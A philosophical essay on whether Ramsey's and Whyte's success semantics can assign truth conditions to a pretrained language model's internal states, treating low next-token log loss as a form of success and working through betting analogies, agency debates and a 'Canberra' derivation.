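# Next-token prediction as success in Ramsey's theory of belief

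## Ramsey's account of belief and what a pretrained language model is trained to do

Success semantics is the theory that a belief's truth condition (how things must be for the belief to be true) is the condition under which actions based on the belief succeed. The idea goes back to a short passage that the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1927. Later philosophers, including J. T. Whyte, developed it into a general account of how a brain state can be about something outside the brain.

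Language models raise the same problem about their internal states. A pretrained language model is a computer program trained only to predict how a text continues. Its internal states are patterns of activity that affect its predictions, and the problem is whether any of them are about something and can be true or false, as beliefs can. If success fixes what a belief is about, and accurate prediction is a kind of success, Ramsey's idea should give an answer, but whether it does depends on the details of the theory and the training.

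### Ramsey's chicken

Ramsey (1903–1930) became a fellow of King's College, Cambridge, in 1924 and did all his work in logic, economics and probability before he was 27 (Armendt, 2003, *Frank Plumpton Ramsey*). The passage on success comes from his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with the philosopher G. E. Moore.

His subject there was judgment. When someone judges that Caesar was murdered, there is something in the mind, perhaps some words or images, and something in the world, Caesar and his murder. Ramsey wanted to know what relation between the two makes the first a judgment about the second. A judgment cannot always be a relation between a mind and a fact, because people also judge falsely. Someone who judges that Caesar died in his bed cannot stand in any relation to the fact that he did, because there is no such fact.

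Ramsey thought truth was easy to explain. Saying it is true that Caesar was murdered is just an emphatic way of saying that Caesar was murdered. The hard part is explaining what makes a state the judgment that Caesar was murdered rather than a judgment about something else. Explaining that also explains when the state is true.

Ramsey's example of the simplest kind of belief is a chicken that has eaten a certain kind of caterpillar, with unpleasant results, and now avoids them. Saying that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous may mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. But the caterpillars may also be green and hairy, so something has to connect the chicken's behaviour with poison rather than greenness. Ramsey suggested that the connection lies in what makes the behaviour useful. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, but if they are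 not, the chicken misses a meal for no benefit. He then generalised that "any actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" might count as a belief that p. Such a belief is true if p, that is, if the actions are useful.

The condition has to be both necessary and sufficient for the chicken's behaviour to be useful. If a hawk always waited near the caterpillars, avoiding them would be useful even if they were harmless. Poison would then no longer be necessary, and there would be less reason to call the behaviour a belief about poison. The belief is also not about the caterpillars containing some chemical or other. Poisonous caterpillars must contain one, but this is not sufficient, because harmless caterpillars contain chemicals too and the chicken gains nothing by avoiding those.

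Ramsey noted in a footnote that if believing that p consists in doing things that are useful if and only if p, then calling the belief useful means calling those actions useful, and they are useful exactly when p is true. Critics of pragmatism, the school that explained truth by practical value, liked to point to beliefs that are useful and false. The chicken's kind of belief cannot be both, because it is defined by the conditions under which the chicken's actions are useful.

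Ramsey was tentative about this account. He wrote that the view "might well be held" for this kind of belief and that an exact analysis would be very difficult. He did not apply it to beliefs expressed in words, which he discussed next. He also identified the chicken's belief with parts of its behaviour. Later versions of the theory treat the belief as a state inside the animal that causes the behaviour, and asking about a model's internal states requires this later form.

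### Whyte's formula and the biscuits in the cupboard

Ramsey did not define "useful". In 1990, Whyte replaced usefulness with the satisfaction of desires. On his formula, quoted in *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012), a belief's truth condition is whatever "guarantees the fulfilment of any desire by the action" that the belief and the desire would together cause.

Suppose that Anna wants a biscuit and believes that there are biscuits in the cupboard. The desire and the belief together cause her to go to the cupboard. She gets her biscuit if the biscuits are there, so, on Whyte's formula, her belief is true if the biscuits are there. The formula includes the word "any" because the same belief can combine with different desires to cause different actions. If Anna had wanted to keep the biscuits from a child, she would have locked the cupboard, and if she had wanted to avoid temptation, she would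 have stayed out of the kitchen. The belief contributes the same condition to the success of each action. The formula includes the word "would" because Anna can have the belief without ever acting on it.

Success semantics explains what a belief is about by the success of the actions it leads to. David Papineau, who defends a version of this view in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, gives the standard reason against the simpler theory that a belief is about whatever causes it. A real ice-cream can cause you to believe that there is an ice-cream in front of you, but so can a plastic one or a hologram. If the cause determined what the belief is about, the plastic ice-cream would make the belief true. Success distinguishes these cases because only a real ice-cream satisfies a desire to eat one.

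Papineau also gives an example that shows what Whyte gained by moving from usefulness to desire. People who face an unavoidable fight may believe that they will come out unhurt. Evolution may well have favoured this belief even in those who will be hurt, because it stops them from flinching. If every kind of usefulness counted, injury would not make the belief false, which is absurd. But a coward whose strongest desire is to stay unhurt goes into the fight because of the belief, and he gets what he wants only if he escapes injury. Defining success as the satisfaction of desire therefore gives the belief the right truth condition, which is that he will come out unhurt.

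The formula presupposes an account of what satisfies a desire, and that account must not rely on the truth conditions of beliefs, or the theory will be circular. On Papineau's selection-based account, a desire is satisfied by the result for which evolution or an individual's learning favoured it. Beliefs, in his view, serve to produce whatever will satisfy the desires they combine with, rather than any result of their own. The theory therefore has to define success before it can assign truth conditions to beliefs.

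The success of Anna's trip to the cupboard depends on more than her belief about the biscuits. She must also be right about which room the cupboard is in and which floor that room is on. Any of these beliefs may be wrong if she comes back without a biscuit, and coming back with one shows only that the beliefs were good enough as a group.

The usual reply is to compare many actions that have one belief in common. Nanay sets out this reply with a similar case of cookies in a cupboard. Here, B1 is Anna's belief that the biscuits are in the cupboard.

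| Action | What Anna wants | Other beliefs behind the action |
|---|---|---|
| A1: she goes to the kitchen and opens the cupboard | to eat a biscuit | B2: the cupboard is in the kitchen. B3: the kitchen is on the first floor |
| A2: she answers "in the cupboard" when a guest asks a question | to help the guest find the biscuits | B4: the guest is asking about the biscuits. B5: the guest understands English |
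| A3: she leaves biscuits off the shopping list | to have enough for the week without buying more | B6: the packet is full. B7: a full packet lasts a week |

A1 succeeds if B1, B2 and B3 are all true, A2 if B1, B4 and B5 are, and A3 if B1, B6 and B7 are. The guest's English doesn't affect whether Anna finds a biscuit in the kitchen, and the size of the packet doesn't affect whether the guest understands her. The only requirement common to all three is that there are biscuits in the cupboard, which is the content of B1.

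The method resembles the solution of simultaneous equations. The equation x + y = 5 leaves x open, since x could be 1 or 4 or anything else. Add x − y = 1, and x can only be 3. In the same way each action puts a constraint on several beliefs at once, and a belief that occurs under many constraints has fewer and fewer contents open to it. Three actions are too few to finish the job, though. The table has seven beliefs in it, and six of them occur only once. To pin down B2 one would need other things that Anna does because she thinks the cupboard is in the kitchen, and so on through the list. The theory therefore interprets all of an agent's beliefs together, from the whole range of what the agent does or would do. (Even then a jammed door can defeat an action that rests on nothing but true beliefs, and critics have made much of this.)

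### How pretraining works

To apply Ramsey's theory to a machine, we need something the machine does and a way to measure how well it does it without assuming anything about what its internal states mean. Pretraining provides a candidate for each.

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The weights determine what output the network produces from a given input. They are random numbers before pretraining, and training changes them. The model is trained on a corpus, a body of text that for a large model often contains trillions of words from websites, books, articles and other sources (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

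Software first splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary of OpenAI's *gpt oss* models, for instance, has 201,088 entries. The network then receives a stretch of tokens from the corpus, called the context. For example, the context might be "The biscuits are in the", with each word as one token. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises these lists from layer to layer, using the other tokens in the context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner, the numbers for "it" come to reflect a connection with "class" through these revisions. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal states.

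At the end, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The biscuits are in the", the model might give 0.25 to "cupboard", 0.2 to "tin", 0.15 to "oven", and very small amounts to nearly every other token.

The training program then scores the prediction by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows in the corpus. If the next token is "cupboard", the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A probability of 1 would have given a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of about 4.6. A model that spread its probability evenly over 201,088 tokens would have a loss of about 12.2 every time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the same calculation for the sentence "I really like chocolate", taking the negative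 logarithm of the probability given to each actual next token and averaging the results. Engineers also call this average the cross-entropy loss or the log-perplexity.

A model minimizes its average log loss by matching, for each context, the frequencies with which the possible tokens follow it, not by putting nearly all its probability on the most likely one. Suppose that in the corpus "cupboard" follows a certain context three times out of four and "tin" the fourth time, and that nothing in the context shows which is coming. A model that gives 0.99 to "cupboard" and 0.01 to "tin" has a very small loss when "cupboard" follows but a large one when "tin" does, and its average loss is about 1.16. A model that gives 0.5 to each averages 0.69. The lowest possible average, about 0.56, goes to a model that gives 0.75 to "cupboard" and 0.25 to "tin", the proportions in which the two words occur.

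The loss also measures compression. With base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2, and recording that token takes two bits. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, adds up these lengths over a whole text to get the number of bits needed to store it so that someone who has the model can reconstruct the original. The text takes fewer bits to store if the model predicts it better.

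Backpropagation calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and the training program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After this step, the model assigns "cupboard" a probability slightly above 0.25 in that context. Because the model uses the same weights in every context, the change also shifts its predictions elsewhere, and engineers hope that regularities learned from one text will help with the next. A single passage provides many training examples, because every token in it is the next token for the ones before. The program repeats this process over the corpus until the people running it decide to stop.

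In pretraining, the text exists before the model predicts any of it. Somebody wrote "cupboard", and the word stays there whatever probability the model gives it. A bad prediction does not affect the context for the next one either, because that context contains the word from the corpus and not the model's prediction. This changes when people use the trained model to write, since the program then adds the model's chosen token to the context and runs the model again. When Anna takes a biscuit, there is one fewer in the cupboard, but when a model in pretraining predicts "cupboard", only its weights change.

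Laboratories still judge pretrained models by this measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a standard for comparing different developers' models. Testing, like training, uses text that already exists. OpenAI released figures for 13 models with the proposal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that these figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

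Developers train chatbots in a second stage to answer questions, write code and behave well. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on that stage. A base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, has been trained just to continue texts. This helps with Ramsey's question because there is only one measure of success to consider.

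Suppose some internal state leads a pretrained model to give "cupboard" a high probability after "The biscuits are in the". If "cupboard" is the next word in the corpus, the prediction scores well, even if the writer was lying or mistaken. But most people who write such a sentence believe it, and most people who believe such a thing about their own kitchen are right. A state that varied with what the writer believed, or with where the biscuits were, would therefore often lead to good predictions too. If accurate prediction counts as success, are the model's states true of the words that come next, the beliefs of the people who wrote them, or the things those people were writing about?

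## Whether an accurate prediction can count as a success in Ramsey's sense

Anna succeeds when she gets the biscuit she wanted. A pretrained model that gives "cupboard" a high probability gets a low log loss if "cupboard" comes next. Whether the low loss can replace the satisfied desire depends on the four roles that desires play in success semantics. First, desires give a standard of success that one can apply without knowing what the belief means. Second, they differ from occasion to occasion, which helps to isolate one belief among the several behind an action. Third, the agent satisfies them by acting. Fourth, they can go unsatisfied, so failure is possible.

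Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but a low loss could count as success in Ramsey's theory even if models have no desires.

### A standard that does not depend on meaning

Whyte's formula needs an independent account of fulfilment, which he gave in "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991). Chandler (2006) breaks this account into three steps in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*.

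Whyte began with what he called basic desires. Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and gets some. Getting it ends the desire and makes the person more likely to go to the fridge the next time the desire arises. Whyte proposed that a basic desire is for whatever has both effects. Ending the desire is not enough, because a glass of sour milk can end hunger without making anyone more likely to drink another. The formula then gives truth conditions for the beliefs that combine with basic desires to cause actions. Those beliefs in turn help to explain the remaining desires, such as the desire to be cremated, which no longer exists by the time it is fulfilled. Such a desire is for whatever would result from the actions it causes if the beliefs behind those actions were true.

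Whyte saw that the account of basic desires needed revising. If a friend slips biscuits into Anna's bag without her noticing, she has the biscuits she wanted, but her desire does not go away. If she eats a convincing imitation, the desire goes away and she returns to the same shop, although she wanted real biscuits. Whyte therefore counted only results that would still end the desire and encourage the same action however much her senses improved. Critics replied that we must already know what Anna wants to know which improvements matter, such as being able to distinguish real biscuits from fake ones rather than one subatomic particle from another.

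Chandler objects to the step from desires to beliefs. The formula covers *any* desire with which a belief would combine. A belief that there is chocolate in the fridge might combine with both a basic desire to eat it and a wish to leave some to one's grandchildren. To apply the formula to that belief, we would already need to know what fulfils the second desire, which the belief was supposed to help us find out. If the belief combines with the basic desire alone, the formula applies, but there is no further desire to explain.

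Pretraining has neither problem, so on this point prediction does better than the desires it is meant to replace. The log loss depends only on the model's probabilities and the token that came next. Calculating it does not require inferring the model's goals from its behaviour, or allowing for cases in which the model mistook a fake for the real thing. Chandler's objection does not apply either, because there is only one measure of success and we know what satisfies it before we ask about any internal state.

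However, the standard comes from outside the model, since people chose it and wrote the program that applies it. Whyte tried to work out what an agent desires from what ends the desire and what reinforces the agent's behaviour. Nothing in pretraining corresponds to a desire ending, since a good prediction is followed by the next one. Reinforcement has only a loose counterpart. When Anna finds chocolate in the fridge, she becomes more likely to repeat the trip she made. The training program, however, raises the probability of "cupboard" whether the model had given it 0.9 or 0.01, because the corpus supplies the right answer.

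### One aim in many contexts

Anna's belief about the biscuits led her to the kitchen, helped her answer a guest and kept biscuits off her shopping list. Suppose she had only wanted something sweet. Her trips to the cupboard would then have succeeded just as well if the cupboard had held chocolate, so her successes would not make her belief one about biscuits in particular. Only another desire, such as the wish to give the guest a correct answer, would distinguish a belief about biscuits from one about chocolate.

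A pretrained model resembles this simpler Anna because its measure of success stays the same while the context varies. Suppose that the same internal state is active after "The biscuits are in the", where it raises the probability of "cupboard", and after "Anna opened the cupboard and took out a", where it raises the probability of "biscuit". In each context it combines with different states, perhaps one that reflects the grammar of the sentence and one that reflects who is speaking. Those other states also occur without it. The method of simultaneous equations that Nanay describes for beliefs therefore applies here, with contexts in place of desires, and can separate one state's contribution to the predictions from the contributions of the others.

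An agent with a single aim can still have beliefs about many subjects. A professional gambler may want only money and still bet on horses, elections and the weather. Bets based on her belief that the favourite is lame win under different conditions from bets based on her belief that the mayor is unpopular, and this difference is enough to distinguish the two beliefs.

The model's predictions are also correct under different conditions, since "cupboard" has to come next in one place and "biscuit" in another. But these are all conditions on the text. It is as if the gambler could bet only on what the newspaper will print about the races. Knowing a lot about horses would help her, but if the newspaper misprinted the winner's name, the bookmaker would pay out on the misprint. Varied contexts can thus distinguish one internal state from another, but they do not supply a second purpose, for which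 the things the text describes would matter rather than the text itself.

### Predictions and bets

Anna gets a biscuit by going to the cupboard, whereas a model in pretraining that gives "cupboard" a probability of 0.25 does nothing to put the word into the text. This difference seems large partly because it compares the wrong things. Anna's trip does not put the biscuits in the cupboard, and the chicken does not make caterpillars poisonous by avoiding them. In each case, the action has a good result only if something is true independently of it. The next token therefore corresponds to the biscuits' being in the cupboard, and the low loss to Anna's getting one.

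A bet has this structure as well, and for log loss the comparison is exact. Take the context in which "cupboard" comes next three times out of four and "tin" the fourth time. A gambler starts with £100 and in every round has to stake all her money, divided between the two words as she likes. The bookmaker pays back double whatever she staked on the word that comes up. If she had put a share *p* of her money on that word, her money is multiplied by 2*p*. The natural logarithm of her wealth therefore changes by

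ln 2 + ln *p* = ln 2 − (log loss).

After four rounds, three with "cupboard" and one with "tin", a gambler who always put 0.75 of her money on "cupboard" and 0.25 on "tin" has £168.75 (£100 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5). One who split her money evenly still has £100. One who put 0.99 on "cupboard" has £15.52, because she lost 98% of her money in the "tin" round. The division that makes the gambler's wealth grow fastest in the long run also gives the model its lowest average loss.

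The gambler, however, risks her own money and can spend what she wins, and her winnings change what she can do in the next round. A model in pretraining has no stake to lose, and its prediction does not affect the text it has to predict next.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) takes this last fact to mean that a pretrained language model is not an agent. He compares two systems, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. After each attempt the training process supplied the correct label, and AlexNet's answer had no effect on which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Its moves changed what appeared on the screen, and a move that scored nothing immediately could be necessary for a high score later. DQN's learning method credited rewards to the earlier moves that had led to them.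 Butlin argues that agency requires learning of this kind, in which a system comes to produce outputs because of what they make possible later.

Pretraining resembles AlexNet's training in that the data supply the correct output, here the next token, and the model never learns to choose an output for its effect on later inputs. Butlin thinks that whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. He therefore denies that a pretrained model becomes an agent when people use it to write a long text, even though each token it produces then becomes part of its input.

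Butlin's requirement for agency is strict. It excludes most systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because playing one machine does not change the situation in which the system makes its next choice. Such a system still does something, in an ordinary sense, that earns a reward. A defender of prediction can therefore grant that pretrained models are not agents in Butlin's sense and reply that Ramsey's account requires only an output that succeeds if a certain condition holds and not otherwise. A drawback of this reply is that AlexNet's labels also meet the weaker requirement.

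A prediction is in one way less exposed to bad luck than an ordinary action. Anna can have only true beliefs and still fail because the cupboard door is locked. Whyte tried to deal with such cases by adding a further belief, that nothing will get in the way. Nanay answers that people often act without this belief. They merely lack the belief that there *is* an obstacle, and they may be unsure of success. If we define the extra belief as whatever else must be true for the action to succeed, then true beliefs do guarantee success, but only by definition. Pretraining has no such obstacles, because once the model has given its probabilities and the next token is known, the loss follows by arithmetic.

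### Turning the loss into success or failure

Anna either gets her biscuit or doesn't, whereas a log loss can be any number from zero upwards. A truth condition divides the possible cases into those in which the state is true and those in which it is false. To derive a truth condition from the loss, anyone who counts accurate prediction as success has to say how low the loss must be.

The simplest proposal is to call a prediction successful if the model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5, which means a loss below about 0.69. But if no word follows "The biscuits are in the" more than a quarter of the time, even the best possible prediction always fails this test. Another proposal is to call a prediction successful if the token with the highest probability comes next. This ignores most of what the loss measures. A model that gives "cupboard" 0.99 and one that gives it 0.75 both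 rank it first, so they are right equally often, but the first has about twice the average loss in the example with the tin.

To assess degrees of belief, Ramsey judged mental habits by their results in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) quotes a passage in which he praises or blames a habit according to how closely the confidence it gives us matches how often it "leads to truth". This standard fits log loss well, since a model also gets its lowest average loss by matching its probabilities to the proportion in which each word comes next.

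This standard is awkward here because it judges the habit over many cases, so a single prediction of "cupboard" is neither a success nor a failure. It is also stated in terms of truth. For a habit of prediction, "leads to truth" would presumably mean that the expected word comes next, which assumes that the model's expectation is about words. Log loss was attractive because we could apply it without deciding what the model's states are about.

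A better test compares the loss with what it would have been without the state. Suppose the model gives "cupboard" a probability of 0.25 and "tin" 0.2 when the state is active, and would have given them 0.05 and 0.3 without it. If "cupboard" comes next, the state has reduced the loss from 3.00 to 1.39. If "tin" comes next, it has increased the loss from 1.20 to 1.61. The state therefore succeeds when it raises the probability of the token that comes next and fails when it lowers that probability, so no threshold is needed. This is close to Ramsey's treatment of the chicken, in which avoiding the caterpillar is useful or not compared with eating it.

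Unlike the chicken's situation, though, the model's does not determine what the alternative is. Someone has to replace the state with another pattern of activity to find out what the model would have predicted without it. The substitute could be a row of zeros, an average over many contexts or the pattern from some other sentence. Each may change the probabilities differently, so the state may raise a token's probability on one comparison and lower it on another. A defender can draw a sharp line between success and failure, but has to justify the choice of comparison.

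If "cupboard" comes next three-quarters of the time in a given context, a model that gives it a probability of 0.75 has predicted as well as the context allows, but it will still score badly about one time in four. Whyte's formula, which guarantees success, was made for full belief. Ramsey noted in "Facts and Propositions" that people discussing a single simple proposition usually left partial belief to the theory of probability. Nearly everything a language model produces is partial. Prediction therefore requires a weaker link to success, in which the right condition makes a good score more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

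### What Ramsey set aside, and who benefits

In his remark about the chicken, Ramsey writes about useful actions and doesn't mention desires. If a defender also defined success as usefulness, they wouldn't need to find anything like a desire in the model. But this might bring back the problem that Whyte solved by defining success in terms of desire, which is that false beliefs can be useful. For example, the belief that you will come out of a fight unhurt can be useful even if you do get hurt. This problem arises when every kind of usefulness counts. If only low loss counts, a prediction's other benefits can't affect the truth condition.

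A different difficulty is that, in the sentence after the remark, Ramsey says he does not want to discuss the chicken's kind of belief. In this symposium with Moore, he prefers to discuss beliefs "expressed in words, or possibly images or other symbols, consciously asserted or denied". Nanay takes this as an explicit statement that the account should not extend to such beliefs. Ramsey's wording is milder. His reason is that beliefs in words are the most proper subject for logical criticism, and he does not argue that usefulness is irrelevant to them.

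Ramsey explains beliefs held in words differently. Someone who has such a belief has names in mind, combined in a certain way and accompanied by a feeling of belief. The names mean objects, and the meaning of the whole results from the meanings of the parts, so usefulness alone no longer determines what the belief is about. But Ramsey returns to usefulness when he asks why anyone should want to have a feeling of belief towards a sentence when things are as it states. He answers that the effects of belief are then "more often satisfactory" than those of disbelief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also wrote in the same paper that the essence of pragmatism was to define a sentence's meaning by the actions to which asserting it would lead, or more vaguely by its possible causes and effects. So he connected words with actions, although he never worked out how the simple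 formula he had offered for the chicken would apply to sentences.

It is doubtful that a model's internal states belong among the beliefs Ramsey set aside, in which a person has a sentence in mind and consciously accepts it. Although a language model takes in words and predicts words, a pattern of activity that raises the probability of "cupboard" need not involve accepting a sentence in this way. It is more like the chicken's aversion to caterpillars, a disposition left by earlier encounters, though the model's encounters were with words. Ramsey's restriction does not rule such a state out, but someone who defends accurate prediction as a success also cannot use his account of names to explain what the state is about.

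The word "useful" raises a further problem because things are usually useful *to* someone. The chicken benefits from avoiding poison, but it is much harder to say who benefits when a model in pretraining predicts "cupboard".

The model is one candidate for what benefits from an accurate prediction. A prediction that gives the actual token a probability close to 1 leads to almost no change in the weights, but a thing can last without benefiting from lasting. Butlin recalls an example from the philosophy of biology in which a leak in a gas hose lasts because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though the leak gains nothing from this. To say that a model gains from keeping its weights, one would first have to show that it has interests, and the loss is not evidence that it does.

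The model's makers do have interests, and they want the loss to fall. But individual predictions are no use to them, because they already have the text and can look up the next word. They want the trained model, which they hope to turn into something that answers questions or writes code. If their purposes defined usefulness, the most useful state could differ from the one with the lowest log loss. Someone who wants correct answers, for example, may be better off with a model that gives a common falsehood low probability, even though the corpus contains it.

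This leaves the possibility that the prediction is useful to nobody, and that "useful" just means having a low loss. A defender can accept this. Choosing low loss over some other score would not be arbitrary, because the training program used low loss to adjust the weights. Whether such a history gives the model's parts functions, as evolution gave the heart one, is a separate question. But on this view the prediction need not matter to the model at all, whereas the chicken's belief mattered to the chicken.

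### Nanay's narrower theory

Nanay thinks that Whyte's theory fails for beliefs in general, but he keeps part of it. His version covers only the mental states that immediately precede and guide an action, which he calls pragmatic representations. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent where it is, how large it is and how heavy it is. Getting these things right makes success more likely but does not guarantee it, since the apple might explode.

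Pragmatic representations are not beliefs, and Nanay supports this with a demonstration from science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left and try to throw a ball into a basket. They miss at first and then learn to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn the throw. While relearning it, they see the basket in front of them, and their beliefs about where it is stay the same. The state that guides the throw changes as their aim improves, so it must be something other than these beliefs.

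The theory needs a strong sense of "more likely", in which a correct pragmatic representation makes its action more likely to succeed whatever else is in the person's mind. Whether Anna's true belief that there are biscuits in the cupboard makes her more likely to find them depends on her other beliefs. It doesn't help if she thinks the cupboard is in the garage. Nanay identifies the representation's correctness condition with the condition that makes success more likely in the strong sense. Because reaching for an apple is part of grasping it, he adds that the action must not be merely part of a larger action whose success the representation also makes more likely.

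Counting an accurate prediction as a success seems to suit the last internal state before a model's output. In a typical language model, that state is a list of numbers, which a fixed calculation turns into a probability for every token. Nothing else in the network can affect this calculation. If the state favours "cupboard" and "cupboard" comes next, the prediction scores well whatever happened in the earlier layers. But the effect of an earlier state, such as one that reflects where the biscuits are, depends on what the later layers do with it.

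The last state could have only very limited content. Nanay considers a woman named Judy who wants to slap Archibald Leach, which was Cary Grant's real name. Her movement is the same whether she thinks of him as Leach or as Grant, so the state that guides her hand represents where the face is, not whose it is. By the same reasoning, if a biscuit recipe and a murder story happened to produce the same final list of numbers, the two states would have the same content. That content would concern which tokens come next, not biscuits or murder.

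Even this assumes that giving probabilities is an action. Nanay's examples are bodily movements, and he leaves mental actions out of his theory, partly because he is unsure that they have mental antecedents. A model in pretraining makes no bodily movements, and its output is more like deciding on a bet than placing one. Nanay's theory therefore does not apply to the model as it stands, though a defender could base a similar account on it. That account would also need another explanation for the states in the earlier layers, which are the ones most likely to reflect what a text is about.

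### What a defender has to give up

Low loss is a standard of success that does not depend on meaning, and a suitable comparison also lets us define failure. Varied contexts can partly replace varied desires, because they can separate the contributions of different states, but every success still depends on the text. The model also accomplishes less than Anna or even the gambler, because its output helps determine a score but does not change what comes next in the corpus or earn the model anything.

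Someone who counts accurate prediction as success can therefore keep Ramsey's connection between a state and the condition under which it is useful, but not much of what Whyte added. The condition no longer guarantees success, and it concerns a single measure rather than whatever the agent desires. They must also accept that a state can have a truth condition even if the system it belongs to neither acts for a goal nor benefits from success. Anyone who thinks only agents can have beliefs will reject this, or will say that the model's states have truth conditions but aren't beliefs. Those who accept it should expect states of AlexNet, and probably of a spam filter, to have truth conditions too.

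## How predictive success yields truth conditions about text

If an accurate prediction counts as a success, the most direct way to derive truth conditions from that success leads to the corpus-directed reading. On this reading, a pretrained model's states are true or false depending on what comes next in the text, regardless of what the writer believed or what the world is like.

### From "Canberra" to the state behind it

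Suppose the context is "The capital of Australia is" and each city's name is one token. Some internal state leads the model to give "Canberra" a high probability. The derivation has seven steps.

1. The model's output is a list of probabilities, and it succeeds if its log loss is low.
2. The log loss depends only on these probabilities and on the token that comes next in the text.
3. Moving probability to "Canberra" from all the other tokens lowers the loss if "Canberra" comes next and raises it if any other token does.
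4. The internal state has this effect on the probabilities. If an experimenter replaces it with a neutral pattern of activity, "Canberra" loses probability and the other tokens gain it.
5. The state therefore contributes to success if "Canberra" comes next and to failure if it does not.
6. On Ramsey's account, a state is true under the condition in which what it leads to succeeds.
7. In this context, then, the state is true if and only if "Canberra" comes next.

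Step 2 removes Australia from the truth condition, because the city of Canberra can affect the loss only by affecting what people wrote. By the same reasoning, a state of the model that favours "Sydney" is true whenever the writer has made the common mistake of taking Sydney for the capital.

Anyone who rejects success semantics will stop at step 6. Step 4 depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the state. Step 7 says "in this context" because the same state may favour "Canberra" in one context and "parliament" in another. To find a single content for the state, we would have to compare its contributions across many contexts, as we did with Anna's actions.

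### A corpus with two answers

Suppose 70% of the texts containing this context continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". The table gives three models' losses in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Probability of "Canberra" / "Sydney" | Loss if "Canberra" comes next | Loss if "Sydney" comes next | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
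| 0.01 / 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 3.23 |

The model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 scores 0.35 better than the first model on each of seven texts out of ten, but 3.40 worse on each of the other three. It would overtake the first model only if fewer than about 9% of the texts continued with "Sydney". Confidence in the truth lowers the score here, and confidence in the falsehood lowers it even more, but only because "Sydney" is the rarer continuation. If the shares were reversed, the best model would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.7.

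I made these shares up, but a corpus could well favour the wrong city. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) thinks that "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja".

A probability of 0.7 for "Canberra" is therefore not 70% confidence that Canberra is the capital. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the general point that a model's probabilities "concern the next token, not the strength of belief". It considers getting round this by asking the model whether Canberra is the capital and treating the probability of "yes" as the model's degree of belief. But the derivation also applies to this answer. In a pretrained model, the state that produces "yes" is true if "yes" comes next, which depends on who is answering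 the question in the text.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor trained to predict whether statements are true. It distinguishes facts about the world from acts of communication, such as someone writing that Sydney is Australia's capital. It could assign a probability of 0.99 to the statement that Canberra is the capital and 0.3 to the statement that a writer names Sydney. In ordinary pretraining, the model assigns only one probability to each token, and the loss scores it as a forecast of the text.

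A probability of 0.7 also makes step 6 harder to apply. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-situated*, hold that success fixes the content of full beliefs only. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not may stay at home to avoid a wet picnic, but a belief of that strength doesn't guarantee that the action will succeed. Dokic and Engel therefore first settle the content by asking what would make the person's actions succeed if the belief were full, and then bring in degrees.

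If the model put all its probability on "Canberra", its loss would be zero if and only if "Canberra" came next. We can therefore say that a model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3 expects them to those degrees. This makes the content depend on a hypothetical case, because a language model's final calculation never gives any token a probability of exactly 1.

### What "comes next" could mean

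The phrase "what comes next" could refer to four things. The *actual token* is the one that appears next in this document. The *training share* of "Canberra" is the proportion of the context's occurrences in the training corpus that are followed by "Canberra". Its *source probability* is its probability of coming next under the process that produced the texts, of which the training corpus is only a sample. The *writer's continuation* is the word that the writer of the context would have put next.

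They differ in what counts as an error and in whether they give an answer at all.

| Meaning | Example of an error | Unseen text | Memorised text | Text the model generates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual token | The model favours "Canberra" and "Sydney" follows | Has an answer, since the next word already exists | Has an answer, which the model nearly always gets right | Has no answer until the program picks a token |
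| Training share | The model gives "Canberra" 0.9 when its share is 0.7 | Has no answer if the context never occurred in training | Has an answer, often a share of 1 | Has an answer only if the same words occurred in training |
| Source probability | The model gives "Canberra" 0.9 when its source probability is 0.7 | Has an answer | Depends on whether the source includes copying | Has an answer if the source could have produced the words so far |
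| Writer's continuation | The model favours "Canberra" when this writer would have put "Sydney" | Has an answer, though a misprint may hide it | Depends on whether the writer is copying or composing | Has no answer unless we imagine a writer |

The derivation used the actual token because the training program calculates every loss from it. But if a state's truth depends on the actual token, even the best possible model will have a false state in three texts out of ten when nothing in the context shows which city comes next.

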